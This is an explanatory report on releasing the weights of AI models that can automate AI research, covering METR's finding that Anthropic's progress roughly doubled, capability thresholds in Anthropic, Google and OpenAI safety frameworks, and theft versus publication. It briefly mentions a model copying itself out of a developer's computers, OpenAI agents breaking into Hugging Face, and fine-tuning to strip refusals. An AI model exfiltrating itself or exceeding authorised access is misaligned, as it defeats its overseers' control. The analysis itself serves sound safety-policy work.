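# Open-weight release of AI models able to automate AI research

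## Open weights and automated AI research

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Scientists can study its internal workings, and companies can adapt it while keeping their data in-house. The developer permanently gives up control, because downloaded copies run without its help and it cannot recall them.

Losing control of a model's weights matters more when the model can do a good part of the work of AI researchers. Anyone who has the weights could then use the model to produce better models, and perhaps use those to produce still better ones. Several leading developers name this ability in their safety frameworks, though they word the threshold differently. These frameworks are published policies that state which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. People disagree about whether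 anyone should publish the weights of such a model. Much of the disagreement is about what recipients could do with the weights in practice, and how soon somebody else would release an equally capable model.

### Weights, interfaces and source code

A large language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The numbers in those tables are called weights, or parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. An engineer can describe the calculations in a few pages. Nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights, which take a great deal of computing power to produce but can be copied with a fast connection and some disk space.

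Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see the requests. They can also train it further on new examples (fine-tuning). A hospital might do this to fit a model to its own records, while others do it to remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

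A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore log and filter requests, cut off a customer, replace the model at any time, and choose who gets which version. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), these are two variants of one underlying model, and only vetted organisations can get Mythos, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic could not restrict access this way if it published both sets of weights. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the altered weights remain on their servers.

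People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise. Users can rebuild an ordinary program from its source code, but with only a model's weights they can alter the model and not reproduce it, since the training data and training code may remain private. Some licences also restrict what users may do. Being unable to reproduce the model hardly matters to someone who only wants to use it for work, because they need only the weights and enough hardware. It matters more to someone who wants to train a successor from scratch, because the download doesn't include the developer's training recipes.

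The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 include Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi), and DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek). All four come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models.

### What it means to automate AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, including the engineering, the experiments and the generation of ideas. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. They write code to prepare the data, train a small model on it, watch the run for faults and compare the result with a baseline. Then they decide whether the idea deserves a larger and much more expensive trial. Coding is the easiest part of this work to automate, probably because a program can check most of it immediately. Judging which ideas deserve a larger trial is harder to automate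 and to measure, and existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code its engineers produced stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting lines for engineers to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

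Thomas Kwa, who works at the research nonprofit METR, has tried to estimate how much faster research goes when code is written eight times faster, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Some simple arithmetic from the discussion of his post shows how other work limits the gain. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each finished piece of work needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instantaneous, their output could at most double. More generally, if other work takes a share *s* of their time, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*s*. An eightfold rise would then mean that other work had taken an eighth of their time or less, which is hard to believe. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now write far more code per useful idea. One commenter described the second case from experience.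 Faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

Most of the dangerous capabilities in a safety framework concern one kind of harm. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen adds to the risk from pathogens, and governments know what to prepare for. But a model that does AI research contributes to whatever model its user trains next, which might be better at biology, hacking or AI research itself. Better AI research ability could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs, with little human work.

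The same generality makes the danger less direct. After such a model is released, someone must still decide what to build, then pay for and complete a training run, before anyone is injured. Defenders can also use the model's research ability. A developer can test whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, but it has no comparable test for what strangers will eventually train.

### How far the closed developers have got

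The best outside evidence comes from a study of one company, Anthropic, by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley-based organization that tests AI models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the developers it works with, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, and staff surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews.

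METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

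The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

A benchmark trend can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR was confident that it could rule out one of these, faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was still mostly assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas), and saw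 no significant ones. It held this finding tentatively because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more details came in.

Outsiders can't see part of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. These models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, though Mowshowitz concedes that one could still argue this from the released models alone.

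The staff's own estimates are far higher and deserve less weight. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR (2026) had already found in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. If the twelvefold figure were right and the pace of progress had only doubled, something other than individual productivity would be limiting research.

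### Objections to the METR result

METR raised several of the objections itself. The index favors tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. It also gave reasons the acceleration might be understated, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

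The first objection has some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which predates the METR report, found acceleration on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which was based on WeirdML V2. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, which Epoch suggests may explain the steady trend. The data before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change. Still, the results are what we would expect if progress had sped up mainly where developers can train against an automatic grader.

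METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to take them on trust to a degree that METR calls less than ideal, especially because much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If a description of what drives the speed-up is too risky to publish, releasing the weights of the models that do the work would presumably be riskier.

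Another concern is whether the reviewers are independent. Experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* point out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The article is about a separate arrangement, in which six METR employees work with access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, but the same concern applies here. METR's team had not expected to find much, however, which counts against this concern. Mowshowitz also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

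There is fairly good evidence of a marked acceleration on gradable tasks. The claim that AI caused most of it depends more on METR's judgement, and it is still unclear whether messier work has accelerated.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

Anthropic's own position on AI-driven acceleration changed quickly that autumn. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares, on 26 October and amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, compares the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety framework, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. On 10 November it said it had met the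 threshold.

That declaration is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic based it on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said explicitly that it did not rest on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns a trend rather than a single model. However, outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

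Anthropic said in its amended filing of 2 November that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But it has a strong commercial reason to move towards reducing that oversight. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") as the core of the business plan in the original filing, and takes Anthropic to be saying that it will lose to its rivals without it.

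OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have an automated research intern. The word "intern" suggests a system much less capable than the AI researcher the company hopes to have by March 2028. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so the only support for OpenAI's claim is the company's own statement.

These figures would not apply directly to someone who downloaded an equally capable model. Anthropic's acceleration happened at a company with expert staff, private methods and, according to Observer, $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times more computing power to their models than outside users do, which lets them get much more out of the same model.

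## How safety frameworks define the ability to automate AI research

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each set capability thresholds for AI research, the levels of ability at which their own rules call for extra safeguards. The thresholds differ considerably in how much ability they require and how precisely they are defined. But they all describe what a model does for the company that built it, so they are a poor guide to what the same weights would do for someone else.

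### The texts in force

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Under earlier versions, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

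The rewrite also removed the lower of two thresholds for AI research that Anthropic had used since March 2025. The lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was a model that dramatically sped up progress. In February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic now concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

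Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Google now treats AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as one area of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says this is presumably because the two call for similar safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, gives two main reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Both reasons concern hacking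 and containment more than automated research.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was still classifying models under the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra*. In November it published a further document on safeguards, organized by stage (research, use by its own employees, public release) rather than by capability. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes that document in detail. The OpenAI definitions below date from April 2025, and the rewrite may change them.

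### From an assistant to a replacement

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is the lowest of the current thresholds. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At this level, people still decide what to study. The definition doesn't require any particular result, so a model could qualify even if progress hardly changed, for instance because all the researchers were waiting for the same chips.

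A model reaches Google's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" only if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. Google does not define "substantially" or say which years set the historical rates. Because the definition requires past use, a model that has just finished training can't have reached this level, however capable it is. This makes the level difficult to use for anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights at launch.

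Anthropic considers its threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of that doubling. Acceleration from growth in staff or compute doesn't count. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly to the research.

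Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the compute they use for training and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI researchers cannot make chips arrive any faster, compute still only triples, so algorithms would have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient within the year. That would normally take three years, so progress on algorithms has to be three times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic also warns against confusing this threshold with a doubling of researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace. Its first wording in February allowed that confusion, and the company corrected it in April.

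OpenAI's Critical level is much higher. It is meant to capture recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough: a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or several months in which each generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet.

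METR's central estimate for Anthropic, about double the earlier pace, is roughly what Anthropic's own definition requires. The same speed-up at Google would probably count as substantial. At OpenAI it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up required for Critical, though the company could still classify the model responsible as High.

The most demanding definitions require the model to do the whole job. Google's "ML R&D automation level 1" is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. This most naturally means that the model could replace whichever of these teams one picked, though it could also mean that replacing a single team is enough. Anthropic's threshold can also be met in a second way, by a model that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times their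 cost. A model that cost four times as much as the staff it replaced would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

OpenAI's superhuman agent is harder to place because the framework doesn't define "superhuman". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that models already beat people at some narrow tasks. If OpenAI means a different kind of ability, it needs to state the criterion.

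### What counts as evidence

Google runs tests designed to warn that a model is near a threshold, giving the model the tools and inference compute that users would be likely to add. For AI research, it may also consider how much its own work has accelerated. Google says it does not allow this second kind of evidence for weapons or hacking because an attacker may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than the developer did in testing. In AI research, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google does.

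Anthropic relies mainly on the measured or expected pace of progress. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model can automate AI research. Because expected progress is enough, Anthropic could base its November declaration on a forecast. Staff surveys are not a criterion in Anthropic's definition, although the company has used them as supporting evidence. Google's phrase "sources of information about our own progress" is broad enough to include staff surveys.

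OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that the company can repeat on each model, and experts look more closely when the results call for it. OpenAI could confirm the fivefold speed-up only after several months of very fast progress. Outsiders have had little part in these judgements. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the safety document for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, while government institutes in the United States and Britain helped to test the model's hacking ability. Google is not much more open, since it involves outside experts "as needed", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that this leaves unclear when they would be involved and what they would see.

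InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants developers to agree on shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage of measuring the model rather than the company using it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their values, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

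### What each threshold triggers

Several of the safeguards concern weight security, the measures that keep a model's parameters from being copied. Google and Anthropic describe these measures using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Higher levels on the scale are meant to stop stronger attackers. The table lists the thresholds roughly from lowest to highest.

| Threshold | Safeguard |
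|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI must protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard. |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Google recommends security level 3, which adds measures to stop any one person from gaining access alone. |
| Anthropic, either route | Anthropic recommends roughly RAND level 4 for the whole industry, and for itself plans security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. |
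| Google, automation level 1 | Google recommends security level 4, which adds measures to isolate the weights, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. |
| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. |

Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it deploys a model at either of its levels externally or in high-risk internal uses.

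These safeguards are less firm than they may appear. Google's security levels are recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide safeguards by itself. OpenAI phrases its safeguards as requirements, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The only precedent is Astra, which OpenAI concluded had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI then drew up stronger safeguards and prepared to release the model. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a delay and new controls rather than to abandoning the model.

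### The same weights in other hands

A model that doubles the pace of progress at a company with vast compute and private code would meet Anthropic's definition. The same model might have a much smaller or much larger effect elsewhere.

A simple formula shows how far the results could diverge. If the pace of research is *P* = √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is experiment compute, then quadrupling either one alone doubles the pace. Real research is more complicated, and giving the two inputs equal weight is arbitrary.

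The company has 1,000 researchers, and the model does the work of 3,000 more, which quadruples the company's labour and doubles its pace. A university group of 20 then downloads the weights. It can afford only enough inference compute to get the work of 5 extra researchers, so its pace rises by about 12%. A state institute with 20 researchers has a quarter of the company's experiment compute, but it has plenty of other machines on which to run the model. When it downloads the weights, the model does the work of 1,980 more researchers. The institute's labour rises a hundredfold and its pace tenfold, from about 7% of the company's original pace to about 71%.

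All three used the same weights. The company would not have known from its own measurement, a doubling, to expect a 12% rise in one place and a tenfold rise in another. If research depends more on compute than the formula assumes, all three gains would be smaller, and the institute's would shrink the most.

Recipients would also lack the company's tools. Google gives this as a reason for not recommending more than level 3 security at its acceleration threshold. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. This seems right, but the weights could still be very useful. In the example, if the model did only a third as much work without the company's tools, the institute would still work nearly six times as fast. A model that is good at research engineering could presumably also help rebuild some of the missing tools.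 Google makes no allowance for missing tools at its automation threshold, where it warns that an actor with enough compute could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time.

The mismatch can also hide a danger. A company with plenty of researchers but too little compute for experiments might see hardly any acceleration from a model that would greatly speed up the institute's research. Another company might never have used its model for research, so Google's acceleration level could not apply to it. Either company could truthfully report that it had not crossed an acceleration threshold, then publish the weights.

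A model's effect at the developer is a fair guide to whether releasing it would speed up the front of the field. If Google, with its staff, chips and tools, cannot get much acceleration out of a model, then probably no single recipient will use it to overtake the leading companies. Even the institute, after its tenfold gain, is slower than the company was before it had the model. But the main worry Google gives for its acceleration level is that a hostile group with unrestricted access could move on to more powerful models and other dangerous capabilities. That risk depends on how far the group gets from where it started. Google's assumption about effort also compares one group with another, whereas a public release gives the weights to every group at once, including rival developers with large computing budgets.

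Anthropic's threshold is also hard to apply to release decisions. A trend can meet it, as happened in November, but someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know about that particular model.

For weapons, the same frameworks instead use thresholds based on how much a model helps a particular group of people. Google's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear threats depends on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, compared with having no generative AI. One of Anthropic's depends on whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A similar threshold for AI research would apply to a recipient with a specified staff and computing budget and no access to the developer's private code. It would depend on how much faster that recipient could improve its models with the new weights than with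 the best weights already public.

Such a test would be expensive, because improving a model takes months and a lot of compute. A developer could not run it with every kind of recipient, but could run it with a few very different ones, such as a small group with rented chips and a well-equipped institute with too few researchers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not define any of their research thresholds this way.

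## Is releasing weights equivalent to having them stolen?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all require or recommend securing the weights of models that reach their thresholds for AI research. Publishing the weights gives them to everyone, including the people the security was meant to keep out. This seems inconsistent with securing them to prevent misuse, but whether it is depends on why the developer was securing them and on whether publication brings benefits that theft does not.

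### The argument step by step

The argument that release is equivalent to theft has three premises.

1. A safety framework calls for weight security once a model passes a threshold for AI research.
2. The reason for the security is that the model would be dangerous in outsiders' hands.
3. Publication puts the weights in outsiders' hands.

If all three are true, a developer that wants to be consistent must rule out publication above the framework's threshold, explain why publication is different, or drop the security requirement. Because the last option is available, the argument can't show by itself that publication is wrong.

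Weight security is common. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eleven developers whose policies include it. The reasons for it vary. Google DeepMind (2025) explained its security recommendations by pointing out that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

For AI research, Google is concerned about what an outsider would do after getting the weights. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) asked whether such models would spread other dangerous capabilities, or cause AI to advance so fast that nobody could manage it. The current version justifies security at both research levels by the dangers of "unrestricted access", a phrase that describes a public download at least as well as a theft. In its section on weapons and hacking, Google groups "release or unauthorized modification of model weights"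 as events that may let people remove a model's safeguards. Google therefore more or less accepts all three premises.

OpenAI has a different reason for requiring security controls at its High level for self-improvement. It wants to have made good progress on security before any model reaches Critical, which doesn't imply that the weights of a High model would do much harm outside OpenAI. OpenAI worries that at Critical, new risks could appear faster than its oversight can catch them. An outsider running the same model would face that problem too, probably with weaker oversight.

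Security also guards against threats that publication doesn't create, such as an intruder tampering with the developer's own copy or the model copying itself out of the company's computers. Google lists both as reasons for security, but they aren't reasons against publishing, since people who download a model can't alter the original.

The third premise is true, but more holders do not always mean more danger. A state with the only stolen copy gains an advantage over everyone except the developer. If the weights are public, the state's rivals and the people defending against it have them too. Google reasons partly along these lines about hacking, where it thinks very high security is probably not worthwhile because automated defence and social adaptation could respond to a theft. It offers no such reassurance about a model that could replace its research teams, and warns of catastrophe if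 no effective defence exists.

Publishing the weights looks worse than having them stolen, at least when the only question is how many people get access. One might object that any developer that trains such a model already accepts some risk of theft, because no security is perfect. Google, for example, recommends level 3 security at its acceleration threshold, and that level is not meant to stop the most capable states. But accepting a chance that one state gets the weights is very different from making certain that everyone does.

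### What the frameworks say about deliberate release

For a model at either research level, Google must apply the recommended security or judge that less is adequate. One ground for that judgement is that the "benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google thus takes the second way out of the argument, accepting that publication exposes the weights just as theft does but holding that the benefits may justify it.

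Google doesn't list the benefits it would count or describe how it would weigh them against a danger it calls potentially catastrophic. The same clause covers models with dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, so Google did not write it with AI research in mind. The company would also be judging its own release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and this clause is a good example.

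However, the clause applies only to the security condition, and Google would still need its safety case for external deployment. Google's suggested safeguards include limiting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave as intended. Google can only monitor a model that it runs. For a published model, the safety case would have to rest on the model's training, or on evidence that recipients could not do much harm. A release with enough benefits to satisfy the clause could therefore still fail the deployment requirement.

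OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions releasing weights three times but doesn't say whether OpenAI may release a model above a research threshold. Two of the mentions concern testing. The framework gives releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, and it says evaluators should match their methods to the access users will have, such as "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The third lists "releasing weights" among the access conditions that OpenAI might vary from one user to another. Varying access this way makes sense if OpenAI gives the weights to a few trusted organizations, but not if it publishes them.

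Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI's security controls for High models include the rule that "access must be strictly limited". Publishing the weights would break that rule, so on a literal reading OpenAI could not release the weights of a model that is High in self-improvement.

The strict reading seems better, though a more lenient one is possible. OpenAI says in another passage that the controls apply to models "as they are developed", so they might lapse at release. That would leave a large gap, because self-improvement is the only category in which OpenAI's specific requirements at High don't include safeguards against misuse. For biology and hacking, it requires such safeguards before external deployment. But OpenAI also says, as a general rule, that models at High need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment, and a security rule that ended with publication would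 protect very little.

These passages date from April 2025, but they still matter. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October. OpenAI has also said that discussions of international standards need to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

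Anthropic's position has to be inferred from its security recommendation, which is roughly RAND level 4 for the whole industry at its research threshold. No developer can protect weights that well while offering them for download, so if everyone followed the recommendation, nobody would publish a model above the threshold. This inference is uncertain because a developer can recommend strong security and still make an exception for release, as Google does in its clause.

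METR's comparison supports only the start of the argument for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All four are among the eleven developers it lists as having weight security in their policies. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are also on its list of developers with capability thresholds, so the argument applies to them if those thresholds cover AI research. NVIDIA is not on that second list, so the argument, which begins with a threshold, is harder to apply to it. Mistral, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models, is on neither list. A developer's presence on or absence from these lists, which were compiled in 2025, doesn't settle how it treats deliberate release.

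### How theft and release differ in practice

Suppose a developer has just finished a model that passes its research threshold. The table compares six things that might happen next. In the table, "lead" means the developer's advantage over whoever receives the model.

| What happens | Who holds or can use the model | Does the developer know? | What lead it keeps | Which controls survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
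| One state secretly steals the weights | The developer and that state | No | Its training code, data and newer work | None over the stolen copy |
| The developer publishes the weights the same day | Anyone with enough hardware | Yes | Its training code, data and newer work | None that it can enforce |
| The developer publishes the weights a year later | Anyone with enough hardware | Yes | About a year of further progress | Full control for the first year, then none |
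| A thief takes the weights and the training code | The developer and the thief | Perhaps not | Its staff, its computers and later discoveries | None over the stolen copy |
| The developer releases a smaller distilled model | Anyone can run the small model; only the developer has the large one | Yes | The difference in ability between the two | All controls on the large model, none on the small one |
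| Vetted partners host the model | The partners, and customers they admit | Yes, if the partners report honestly | Nearly all of it, unless a partner leaks the weights | Monitoring, limits on access, updates and shutdown |

The equivalence argument is correct that stolen and downloaded copies of the weights are equally hard to control. The six cases differ much more in who gains an advantage and whether anyone finds out.

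Theft by a state is worse than publication mainly because it is secret. The developer goes on believing that it is ahead, and its government may plan on the same assumption. After publication, everyone knows that the state could have the model. The state gets the same weights either way, but publication also gives them to every criminal group, company and government that has the hardware to run them.

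A developer that suspects a state has stolen its weights could publish them so that others can catch up. But if it puts the chance of theft at 30%, there is a 70% chance that publication would give the state a model it never had. Warning its own government or sharing the model with a few trusted institutions would remove some of the advantage the state gained from any theft, without giving the model to everyone.

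Waiting a year to release the weights protects the developer's lead more reliably than it protects the public. If AI has doubled the developer's pace, recipients start about two years of normal progress behind and are unlikely to overtake it. But the model is as capable as it was a year earlier, so a group that had nothing comparable gains just as much from it. The delay helps the public only if people use the year to test the model and prepare defences, or if other models have improved so much by then that this one adds little.

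Theft can also be worse than an ordinary release because a thief inside the developer's network might take the training code, which open releases often leave out. The thief could then use the developer's methods on a larger scale to train a successor, without having to rediscover them.

Releasing a smaller model may be a compromise, since a small model distilled from a large one, or trained on its outputs, usually loses some ability. But a cheaper model isn't necessarily safe. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra eight weeks after it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI placed Terra at the same level. OpenAI says that Terra performs about as well as Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token, though it still recommends Astra for the hardest coding. Terra isn't necessarily a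 distilled model, and these results concern cybersecurity and office work rather than AI research, but they show why a developer should test a smaller model against the threshold instead of assuming that it falls below.

OpenAI's rules ordinarily exempt a distilled model from further safety measures, but only if the original model did not reach the High capability threshold.

OpenAI hosts Terra, a model it considers Critical, for ordinary subscribers and developers, with the protections it built for Astra. It can do this because it runs the model and can change the protections. Hosting by vetted partners keeps most of that control and lets more people use the model, but each partner that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Hosting also lacks some benefits of a release. For instance, outside scientists might not be able to examine the model's internal workings, and a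 customer could lose access at any time.

### Why refusal training offers little protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a mix of safeguards: aligning the model, running it in closed-off environments, blocking harmful uses and monitoring. People who download weights get the model's alignment training but have to supply nearly all the other safeguards themselves, and they may have good reasons not to. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, which a group with few chips might prefer to use for experiments.

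The usual safeguard inside a model is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This works tolerably well for biological weapons because few people have a legitimate need for instructions on making one. But universities and businesses ask for help with AI research every day, such as speeding up a training script, cleaning data or working out why an experiment failed. A hostile laboratory would make the same requests in much the same words. Developers want their models to help with this work, and many of their customers pay for it.

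The danger of a research project depends on its purpose and scale. Thousands of copies of a model working for months to build a more powerful one are more dangerous than one student with a failed experiment, but the individual requests could be identical. A company that hosts the model can see how much a customer uses it and ask why. Once the customer has the weights, nobody else can see how much they use the model or for what purpose.

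According to OpenAI, a developer can argue that a model is robust against malicious users, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Releasing the weights publicly rules out the last two arguments. The robustness argument is also weak here, because the model is helping with a legitimate task. Even where a model does refuse, recipients can train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune these two open-weight models to get around refusals.

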